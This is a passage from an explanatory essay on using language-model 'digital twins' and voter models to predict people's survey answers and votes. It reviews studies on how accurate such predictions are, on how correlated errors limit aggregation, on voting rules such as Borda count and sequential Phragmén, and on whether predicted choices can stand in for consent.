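| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everybody the most common answer works nearly as well as predicting from demographics. That method would have a normalized accuracy of about 75%, so normalized figures alone can make a model seem better at predicting individuals than it is. The interviews and surveys clearly helped. Together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's consistency with their own answers. In a check on 200 participants, the model with both sources agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a version that had no information about the person 64% of the time.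 The model with only demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with the no-information version 75% of the time.

Part of this success came from finding answers people had already given. The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is a legitimate way to predict survey answers, but it won't help much when a question is about something the person has never discussed.

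Participants also played five economic games with real money, in which they decided how much to share with others or whether to cooperate. The personal data didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, while predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Models with the additional data were also slightly worse at telling people apart, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the model with only demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's expressed values without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

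*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. In the study, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, finances and opinions, and their answers to 17 tasks were withheld from the model. Sixteen of these tasks were well-known experiments on judgment, and the other asked whether people would buy various products at given prices. GPT-4.1-mini used the remaining answers to predict the withheld ones and scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. When people repeated the tasks, their new answers scored 81.7% against their original ones. Dividing the model's score by this gives a normalized score of about 88%. The original paper didn't report how well the model did with demographics alone or with no information about the person.

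Some of the errors came from the model giving most of the twins the same answer, even though it had hundreds of answers from each participant. One question offered a choice between a vaccine with a 5% risk of death and a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. About 45% of participants favoured increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it. In another task, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered that the United Nations has 54 African members, which few participants are likely to have known.

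### The same people on new topics

Peng and colleagues gave the people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. Some studies used established designs and others used new ones. The researchers compared people's answers on 164 measures with those of GPT-4.1, which had each person's earlier answers in its prompt. They also ran the comparisons that the earlier paper lacked.

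| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation without personal information isn't zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

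The twins were 75% accurate, but nearly 90% of their improvement over random answers required no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full record did help the model tell people apart, but with a correlation of 0.197, the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They also varied less than real answers on 154 of the 164 measures.

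Extrapolation error would produce roughly this pattern. When people's earlier answers are only weakly related to a new topic, the predictions stay close to the prior, so most people get similar ones. The pattern also makes the twins' average a poor estimate of public opinion. Their average answer differed from the real one by about a third of a standard deviation, so it was about as informative as asking ten randomly chosen participants.

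Choosing a different language model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best overall results, but the correlation was only 0.232. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the dataset did no better.

They also tested whether the 500 answers contained the necessary information. They trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to each new question, which the language model never saw, and used it to predict the other participants' answers. Even with 650 people's answers as training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the limited information in the record. Someone's personality scores, financial habits and opinions on other subjects may not reveal much about what they think of hiring algorithms. Still,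 the language model matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers, which is useful when nobody has answered the question yet.

The twins did worse at telling people apart on political questions and on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, which are the kinds of questions voters disagree about. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views, so errors in predicted votes might fall mostly on people who already have less influence. Better data may reduce this problem. In the rewritten study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone to 5.2 with interviews and surveys, the same as the gap in how consistent people's own answers were.

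Published tests may overstate how well models handle new questions, because language models learn from text that includes famous experiments. A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can predict its usual result without any insight into the participants. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option they already have, and Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one.

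### Newer models and other kinds of record

Several studies from 2026 repeated these tests with newer language models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same 17 tasks as Toubia and colleagues. Their six models, which included DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate, so none clearly beat the original 71.7%. Correlations between predicted and actual answers across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across several questions for one person were much higher, as one would expect from models that can predict how people generally answer. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 bias effects found in the human sample, while the other five models reproduced five to seven. Those five also refused the risky vaccine far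 too rarely, in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether models can adjust to events, using surveys that the same people answered at several points in the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or the main news. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed how well they predicted people's answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash's score stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. A charity therefore shouldn't assume that adding this week's news to Ana's prompt will bring her model up to date.

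Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with data from a long-running German household survey. They gave Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 up to 766 earlier answers from each of 500 people, then tested the models on 183 other questions. The highest accuracy was 78.8%. The highest correlation was 0.590, three times the figure from Peng and colleagues. In one set-up, Qwen 3's accuracy was 76.2% with each person's full set of earlier answers and about 65% without them. The earlier answers helped most on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong, which suggests that the model was learning something about individuals.

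Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey probably contains more information about what distinguishes people. Another likely reason is that they chose the test questions at random from the same survey. Someone's answers about rent, employment and household equipment reveal much about their other answers on the same subjects, even with near-duplicates removed. Only 3.8% of the test questions, about seven, concerned attitudes, values or personality. The study is strong evidence that a model can fill in missing facts about a person's life, but little evidence of how well it can predict that person's votes.

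A model may predict a person's answers better from a few relevant earlier answers than from their full record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) predicted whether people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset would buy particular products. Given a person's full record, gpt-5.4-nano was right 57% of the time on one set of answers and 56% on a repeat set. Software then selected seven earlier questions, about restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote a rule for when to use them. With only those answers and the rule, accuracy rose to about 62% on both sets, for people and products not used to develop the rule. The larger gpt-5.4 showed no reliable improvement when it read the full record. Even the better method was well below the 85% rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers. The rule is also specific to shopping,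 and a question about identity checks would need a different one.

Records people made for other purposes may help prediction even less. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's social media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Adding the posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. These are older models, and newer ones may get more from the same posts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about designs like Grandi's voting avatars, which would learn partly from a citizen's emails and posts.

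### Predicting choices between policies

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested predictions that are much closer to votes. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma) on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored about 70%. All six models are small or early by current standards, and Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reports the same experiment without adding newer ones.

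In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that assumes people always prefer their own side's proposals. They scored between 65% and 77% when both policies came from the same candidate, where party loyalty gives no guidance. This shows that they learned something beyond left and right, but part of what they learned may have been which policies are popular with everybody. A rule that always chooses the policy that did better among the other volunteers would be harder to beat.

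The models received facts such as a test volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of the volunteer's own choices. Two left-wing men of the same age from Rio with the same education would get identical predictions on every question. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can predict new people's answers to questions that others have already answered, whereas a voter model has to predict a known person's answers to new questions. Accuracy was higher for left-wing and college-educated volunteers. In some cases, a model gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

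The results for the whole group were more encouraging. The researchers measured each policy's popularity by how often it won its comparisons, then checked how well a small sample could reproduce the scores from all 267 volunteers. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. Adding predictions for some of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo helped even more when it predicted further choices by people already in the sample from some of their own choices. This is closer to what a voter model does, but the reported gain is in the accuracy of the group's scores, not of the predictions for each person.

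Online consultations offer a more direct test. On Polis, a platform where participants vote on short statements written by one another, most people see only some of the statements, and a system can predict the votes they didn't cast, a task sometimes called preference inference. Small and colleagues (2023) reported experiments on this task in a position paper about the opportunities and risks of using language models on Polis. Fish and colleagues describe those experiments as closely related to their own predictions of how people would rate new statements. In both cases, the person has already given opinions on the subject of the missing answers, so even very accurate predictions wouldn't show that a model could predict the same person's answers on a new subject.

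### Familiar questions and new topics

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears if we compare how much the personal data added instead of the accuracy scores themselves.

| Test | Language model | Accuracy with personal data | Accuracy without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions from a US attitudes survey | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% | 59.3% | 13.5 |
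| Other questions from a German household survey | Qwen 3 | 76.2% | about 65.4% | 10.8 |
| New studies on varied topics | GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 73.4% | 1.4 |
| Games with real money | Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 72% | −1 |

In the two tests with Claude Opus 5.5, "without" means predicting the most common or average answer for everyone. In the other tests, it means running the same language model with no information about the person. The scoring methods also differ, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between the familiar questions and the rest is large.

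Other differences between the studies might explain this gap. Park and colleagues used a stronger model than Peng and colleagues, and they had interviews as well as questionnaires. But the same people's interviews and surveys did not improve their model's predictions in the money games. Several newer models also did no better on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. So far, the kind of question therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the new topics from Peng and colleagues, and it might do better there.

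Most of the encouraging evidence for voter models, including the tests of the food-donation models and of Gordon and colleagues' jury system, comes from questions like those the raters had already answered. These results support using predicted votes to allocate another crate of bread or judge another rude comment, but not when the pantry introduces identity checks, because the tests didn't cover that kind of change.

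Before relying on its models, a charity could test how badly they extrapolate by removing every comparison in which the recipients differed in poverty, training the models on the rest, and measuring how well they predict the removed comparisons. Repeating this for each feature would give a much more accurate estimate of extrapolation than holding back 50 comparisons at random. The charity should also check whether each rater's model does better than making the same prediction for every rater.

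If the models fail this test, the charity can still ask a few raters about the new feature, which would give the models a better starting estimate of everyone else's answers. Park and colleagues found that training the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same survey questions, along with their interviews and surveys, raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. But the conventional model that Peng and colleagues trained on 650 people's answers still couldn't tell the remaining participants apart very well. So by asking some of the raters, the charity may get a good idea of what the group thinks about identity checks but still not know what Ana thinks.

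## Whether individual errors cancel when votes are counted

A count of predicted votes can be right even if the charity doesn't know what Ana thinks. If her model wrongly gives her vote to the pantry and another rater's model wrongly gives his to the shelter, the total is the same as if both models had been right. Supporters of predicted votes rely on this, because individual models are often wrong. Whether the errors cancel depends on which raters the models get wrong and whether the models' errors are correlated, and an accuracy score doesn't show either of these.

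### Sixty voters against forty

Suppose that 60 of 100 voters favour option A and 40 favour option B, and that the models predict each vote with 70% accuracy. A keeps 42 of its own 60 votes and gains 12 of B's 40 by mistake, so its expected total is 54. If A's true share is *s* and the accuracy is *a* for everyone, A's expected share of the predicted votes, *p*, satisfies

$$p-\tfrac12=(2a-1)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

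A's lead over an even split therefore shrinks from 10 votes to 8 at 90% accuracy, and to 4 at 70%. The errors cancel only partly because the larger side has more votes to lose. But A stays ahead on average as long as the models are right more than half the time.

The actual total varies around 54. If the models err independently, its standard deviation is about 4.6 votes, and A gets 50 votes or fewer, and so fails to win, about 22% of the time. With 1,000 voters split in the same proportions, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

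Now suppose that the models are right about 60% of A's supporters and 80% of B's. Overall accuracy hardly changes, at 68%. But A keeps only 36 of its own votes and gains 8 of B's, so its expected total is 44 out of 100. Adding voters still reduces the effect of chance, but A now needs chance to win, so it wins about 8% of the time with 100 voters and almost never with 1,000.

More accurate models can make the result worse, and a charity that tracked only accuracy would not notice. If accuracy is 70% for everyone, as before, and new data raise it to 80% for B's supporters, overall accuracy rises to 74% but A's expected total falls from 54 to 50. The total falls because mistakes about B's supporters had been offsetting some of the mistakes about A's.

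If the models lean towards A instead, and are right about 80% of A's supporters and 60% of B's, A's expected total is 64. A still wins, as it should, but by too large a margin. So a model that tends to give everyone the same answer does little harm to the outcome when the majority holds that answer, but a lot when the majority disagrees with it.

### Errors that lean one way

Language models often predict some groups better than others. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B predict how roughly 10,900 Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. In 2020 both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and Claude's predicted total for the Democratic candidate was off by only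 3.1 percentage points.

The totals for particular groups were much less accurate. In all three elections, Claude overestimated how Republican men were, by 8.5 to 10.6 points, and how Democratic women were, by 3.3 to 8.6 points. This made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. In 2016 the overall total was off by just 0.1 points, but only because the electorate's mix of men and women made the two errors cancel almost exactly. They would not have cancelled in a count among the members of a mostly male trade union.

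Asking again didn't help. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so a majority vote over the runs preserved its mistakes. Counting probabilities instead of whole votes changed the group totals by at most 1.5 points. Qi and colleagues also told the models to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community, and Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 doubled, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. (Only 89 of the voters were Native American, so these figures are rough.)

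Removing information from the profiles had mixed effects. Removing gender cut Claude's largest error for men or women by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Removing race moved its total for Black voters from nearly right to 18.5 points too Republican. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will be fairest when given the least information about people, or the most.

These profiles contained no earlier votes or opinions on particular policies, so a voter model trained on a person's own answers should depend less on stereotypes. But simulating a very large electorate doesn't remove errors that the voters share. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 presidential election with about 330,000 artificial voters based on real social media users. The simulation got 47 of 51 results right (the 50 states and Washington, DC), and its four mistakes all gave Harris states that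 Trump won. Four mistakes in the same direction could be chance, since that would happen one time in eight if each were equally likely to go either way. The researchers nevertheless say the model has a partisan lean, and others have found one in similar simulations.

### Why Borda count tolerates errors

The food charity's decisions are harder to analyse than a choice between A and B, because each model ranks hundreds of recipients. Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule whose result would survive mistakes in such rankings. They described the mistakes with the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from the voter's true one:

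$$\Pr[\text{predicted ranking}]=\frac{\phi^{d}}{Z}$$

Here *d* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter *φ*, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. If *φ* is 0.5, each additional misordered pair halves a ranking's probability. The model then orders two neighbouring options correctly 67% of the time, but the first and last of ten options 99% of the time.

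This seems realistic for a model that learns from comparisons, since close calls should be the hardest to predict. To set *φ*, Kahng and colleagues used the roughly 90% accuracy they reported for the food charity. They treated it as the accuracy for options *κ* places apart in the voter's ranking, counting both ends, rather than for neighbouring options, because the model would otherwise almost never confuse recipients 30 places apart. They proved their result for every possible *κ*.

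Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. The theorem says that if the average scores of two options differ by enough, Borda count will almost certainly put them in the right order despite the errors. More precisely, for any accuracy *β* above one half and any small number *ε*, there is a constant *T* such that

$$\Pr[\text{right order}]\ge 1-\varepsilon^{n}\quad\text{if the average scores differ by at least } 2T\kappa\log\kappa$$

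where *n* is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as voters are added. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, mistakes also became rare quickly as the score difference grew. At the three lowest noise levels, when voters' true rankings were broadly similar, there were none at all.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover the case where 60 voters support A and 40 support the other option. With two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, and a 60–40 split gives a difference of 0.2 in the average score, which is far too small for the guarantee to apply at realistic accuracy.

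Kahng and colleagues also proved that a large family of other rules lacks this protection. These rules compare options two at a time and follow the majority in each comparison, unless the majorities form a cycle. The Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze methods belong to this family. The proof uses an electorate much like the following one.

Sixty voters rank the shelter first, the pantry second and eight other places below them. The other forty rank the pantry first, then the same eight places, and the shelter last. The shelter therefore beats the pantry by 60 to 40 in the true vote. With *φ* at 0.5, the models reverse the two for a third of the sixty, who rank them next to each other, but for fewer than 1% of the forty, who rank them at opposite ends. The shelter's expected total falls to about 40 votes, and it loses. Accuracy is again unequal, even though the noise is the same for every voter.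 As before, adding voters makes the wrong result more certain.

Under Borda count, the pantry scores 8.4 on average and the shelter 5.4. Prediction errors shrink this difference only to about 2.4, so with 100 voters they are almost certain not to change the order. But the pantry beats the majority's favourite under Borda count even when every prediction is perfect, so the rule doesn't protect that favourite from prediction errors.

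Kahng and colleagues' theorems show that a charity that already prefers Borda count can expect its result to survive a fair amount of noise. A charity that wants the option that wins every head-to-head vote needs better models, especially of voters who see little difference between the leading options. The theorems don't settle the old dispute over whether a place that everyone likes should beat one that 60% like best.

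### Where the proof needs independence

To show that serious mistakes are rare, Kahng and colleagues calculate how likely it is that several models all rank an option too low. Suppose that for each voter *i* in a group *S*, the model has to be wrong by at least *bᵢ* places. The proof multiplies the separate probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{all the models in } S \text{ err this badly}]=\prod_{i\in S}\Pr[\text{model } i \text{ errs by at least } b_i]\le\prod_{i\in S}\frac{\phi^{\,b_i}}{1-\phi}$$

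Multiplying the error rates is only correct if the errors are independent. Ten models that are each wrong 30% of the time will all be wrong together about six times in a million if they err independently, but 30% of the time if they always err together. The simulations also drew each voter's errors independently, so they couldn't have revealed this problem.

It is reasonable to treat some errors in the original food project as independent. The project fitted a separate model to each person's answers, so an odd answer from one volunteer affected only that volunteer's model. But all the models used the same list of facts about each recipient. If the pantry starts turning away families without identity papers and the list doesn't record this, none of the models can account for it.

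Voter models built on a single language model share much more. When Ana's record contains little about a question, the language model fills the gap with what it learned in training, and it does so in much the same way for everyone else. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers were closer to the language model's default than to the answers of the people they represented, which suggests that this happens often.

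Statisticians measure the damage with an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* predicted votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates. In the case of votes, a positive correlation means that the models tend to move votes towards the same option. With 100 voters, a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number to 50, and a correlation of 0.1 cuts it to about 9. However many voters there are, the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10 for a correlation of 0.1.

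In the original example, that correlation leaves A's expected total at 54 but makes the actual total vary much more. The percentages in the last row of the table are approximate.

| Predictions when 60% favour A | A's expected share | A fails to win, 100 voters | A fails to win, 1,000 voters | A fails to win, 1 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 54% | 22% | 0.3% | almost never |
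| 60% accurate for A's supporters, 80% for B's, independent errors | 44% | 92% | almost always | almost always |
| 70% accurate, errors correlated at 0.1 | 54% | 41% | 39% | 39% |

A correlation of 0.1 between errors is small enough that someone looking at individual predictions would probably miss it, but it makes a million predicted votes hardly more reliable than a hundred.

### How much language models' errors overlap

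Few studies have directly measured the correlation between voter models, but researchers have measured it in related tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small language models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 attempts were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise that number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

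Voter models should overlap less than this because each one receives a different person's record, but the difference depends on how strongly the record influences the answer. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gave language models descriptions of different people's values. Adding more simulated people improved the survey estimates quickly at first and then hardly at all, and their answers still varied much less than real people's.

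A designer might try to restore independence by building some people's models on one company's language model and some on another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this would help much. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As language models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes may be shared.

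Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested current models on questions closer to voting. They asked sixteen language models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, to estimate how a country's population had answered 961 survey questions. They expressed each model's average error as the size of an equally accurate random poll. The best model was as accurate as a poll of 23 respondents. Together, the sixteen models were as accurate as a poll of 25, compared with the 207 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

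A random poll of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so it is a poor way to settle a question on which opinion splits 60–40. Accuracy also varied widely around the average from question to question. The best model was more accurate than a poll of 23 people on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its squared error. Checking whether the models agreed would not have exposed these failures, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

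Bang and colleagues asked language models for population percentages directly, without modelling any individual, so their results don't show how well a count of voter models would do. Using people's own records should help make the voter models' errors less alike. The study does show that switching or combining language models leaves a large shared error, while providing real results from the same survey helps considerably. In a set of weekly US polls, the best model's estimates were worth 31 respondents. That rose to 38.5 when the model was given real results for three other questions, and to 50.5 when it was given half the survey. Adding twelve other models instead raised it by only 1.5.

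Forecasting researchers have found a way to use models with overlapping errors, but it is awkward for voting because it can give some models negative weights. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 language models estimate the probabilities of events on 94 questions whose outcomes none of them could have learned in training. The simple average of their estimates had a worse error score (0.313) than answering 50% every time (0.25). A statistical method that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions did better, with a score of 0.241. It tended to favour models with unusual errors over accurate ones, and it gave nine of the 15 a negative weight.

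A negative weight makes sense for a forecaster who is reliably wrong, but in an election it would mean treating Ana's predicted vote for the shelter as a reason to choose the pantry. Negative weights would break the one-person-one-vote rule that makes such a system resemble an election. The system has to reduce the shared errors before the count, or estimate them by asking some of the voters.

Adding predictions to a small number of real votes can help even when the predictions share large errors. In the Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero reports, combining a random sample of participants with predictions gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than using the sample alone. A model that provides as much information as a modest number of respondents should add a lot to a very small sample and little to one of several hundred, and it can't replace a full vote.

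### Missing votes in online consultations

Online consultation platforms already predict votes on a large scale, because participants submit far more statements than anyone can read. In a consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast about 892,000 votes on 4,366 statements. That is about 16 votes each, so more than 99% of the entries in a complete table of who supports what would be predictions.

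The platforms fill in missing votes differently. Polis, which Taiwan used when drawing up rules for Uber, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement before sorting participants into groups with similar opinions. The average keeps the statement's overall approval the same but contains no information about the individual. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peace-building, infers missing votes from a language model's representation of the statement's text and patterns in people's earlier votes. The filled-in votes can affect which groups and points of agreement officials hear about.

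Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested such methods on fourteen consultations, seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from the French platform Make.org. They removed some real votes, predicted them and measured accuracy in the usual way. They also asked whether the completed table still gave a faithful picture of the group, using three further measures:

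| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | For how many statements the approval rate, once predictions fill the gaps, is statistically plausible given the real votes |
| Consensus distortion | How far the predictions change a statement's approval in the worst-affected group, averaged over statements |
| Community stability | Whether people who voted alike before the gaps were filled still belong together afterwards |

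For example, suppose 100 people voted on a statement and 60 approved. The 95% confidence interval for its approval rate runs from about 50% to 69%. The statement counts as a hit if filling in everyone else's votes gives 54%, and as a miss if doing so gives 44%. True approval rates should fall inside such intervals about 95% of the time, so a faithful method should score about 0.95.

No method scored above 0.95 on any consultation, and accuracy predicted the new measures poorly. Differences in accuracy explained only 5% of the variation (R²) in the hit ratio, 13% in consensus distortion between political groups and 14% in community stability. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, ranked only fifth or sixth on each of these three measures.

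Accuracy doesn't always reflect such distortions because it doesn't depend on which way the errors go. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite opinions on two statements. A method that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups gets the same number of votes wrong in each group, but it removes the disagreement that the consultation was supposed to reveal. In another of their examples, predictions that are 75% accurate reduce a statement's approval from 80% to 40%.

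Collecting more votes from each person improved accuracy and consensus distortion but barely changed the hit ratio or community stability. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the weaknesses come from the methods themselves rather than from the shortage of data.

The results may be somewhat too pessimistic. The hit ratio treats the people who voted on a statement as a fair sample of everyone. If they weren't, a good method should change the approval rate, and would score worse for it. The best average score for consensus distortion, 21.7 percentage points, seems high, but in two of the three consultations with the necessary group data, statements averaged only about six votes each, so a single wrong prediction could change a group's figure a great deal. The only language model that predicted votes directly was Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards and which the researchers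 tested on just three consultations. Stronger models might do better, but a platform would have to check its own results with measures like these, because higher accuracy wouldn't prove that the overall results had improved.

### What happens to the minority

Even if every prediction is right, the 40 supporters of B lose, which is normal in a single vote. But a system that makes thousands of decisions could leave the same 40 people on the losing side every time. How often they lose depends on how the system combines the raters' models.

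Noothigattu and colleagues' self-driving-car system averages everyone's weights into one model. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this affects a minority. They imagined two groups, each with one list of weights shared by all its members, and gave both lists the same overall size. They calculated that when the groups disagree, the fraction of cases in which the minority gets its way is always less than its share of the population, and that this fraction falls as the groups' values move further apart.

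Applied to the 60–40 example, their formula gives the 40 voters about 37% of the disputed decisions if the groups disagree on half of all cases, and about 26% if they disagree on five cases in six. A majority vote over the separate models would give them none. So averaging treats this minority worse than proportionality would but much better than majority rule does. (The equal size of the lists matters. In the bread example, Ben's large weights let him outvote two other people.)

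The result changes if people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate its weights in the direction opposite to the minority's, so that the average equals exactly what the majority wants. The minority can exaggerate too, but whenever neither side can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Strategic answering seems unlikely among visitors to the Moral Machine, who didn't know that anyone would use their answers this way. It is a more serious worry for a city that announces in advance how it will use residents' answers.

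If one person's model were chosen at random for each decision, the 40 voters would win 40% of the disputes on average, and nobody could gain by lying. Economists have generally disliked such lotteries because they leave too much to chance and ignore the opinions of everyone who isn't chosen. That objection is strong for a momentous decision but weaker for a routine one, such as allocating the day's tenth crate of bread.

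A charity can get a similar result without chance by keeping track of who has won before. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules and suggest them for virtual democracy. Under one of them, sequential Phragmén, the supporters of each winning option share one point, which is added to their running totals. The rule selects the option that will leave its supporters with the lowest totals. If the same 60 people always disagree with the same 40, the larger group wins the first decision and its members get 1/60 of a point each. A second win would raise their totals to 2/60, while a win for the smaller group would give its members only 1/40 each, so the smaller group wins the second decision. After ten decisions, the larger group has won six and the smaller group four.

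The rule also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If a group contains at least *ℓ·n/k* of the *n* voters and its members share an acceptable option in *k* of the decisions, then at least *ℓ* of all the decisions will suit some member of the group. Other rules in the paper give stronger guarantees but require knowing in advance how many decisions there will be, or how everyone will vote in all of them. The charity doesn't have that information, because it can't know what food will arrive next month.

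Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had given too few answers, so the researchers gave each of 197 countries one model and one vote. They designed 100 dilemmas to make the countries disagree. They also trained a combined model on equal numbers of answers from every country. Compared with a simple count of the countries' votes, the combined model made the same choice in 84% of the dilemmas and satisfied the countries just as unequally. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. This small test counts against the idea that a model trained on everyone's answers will blend their views in fair proportions.

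Proportional rules only make sense for decisions that come in a series. A city can't give tenants a 40% say over a rent cap by letting them win another dispute, unless it cares about both disputes to a similar degree. *Generative AI voting* (2024), which simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, found that a proportional method called equal shares made AI representation fairer, especially for people who were likely to abstain. But such a rule divides the decisions according to the predicted votes, so it depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support A and 40 support B. If the models are right about 90% of A's supporters and only 30% of B's, they will predict 18 supporters of B, and a proportional rule will give the minority about 18% of the decisions. If the models predict the majority's answer for everyone, the minority will get no decisions.

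## Whether a predicted choice can stand in for consent

Wrong assumptions about consent don't offset each other the way wrong votes can in a count. Suppose the charity assumes that Ana is happy for a model to vote in her name and that Ben isn't, and it is wrong about both. The total may still come out right, but the charity has used Ana's name against her wishes and left out Ben, who would have agreed.

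The charity might answer that Ana would have agreed if someone had asked her. That answer runs together three claims:

- Ana did consent.
- Ana would consent to this decision, such as sending the bread to the shelter.
- Ana would consent to being represented by a model.

Ana's voter model bears only on the decision, and even there it predicts which place she would pick, not whether she would accept a different one. People often accept decisions they wouldn't have made themselves. Ben prefers the pantry, for example, but he might accept the shelter after losing a fair vote. A hundred comparisons between food recipients also contain no evidence about whether Ana would let a model represent her, since she could agree with every vote it casts and still object to its voting.

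### Agreements that nobody made

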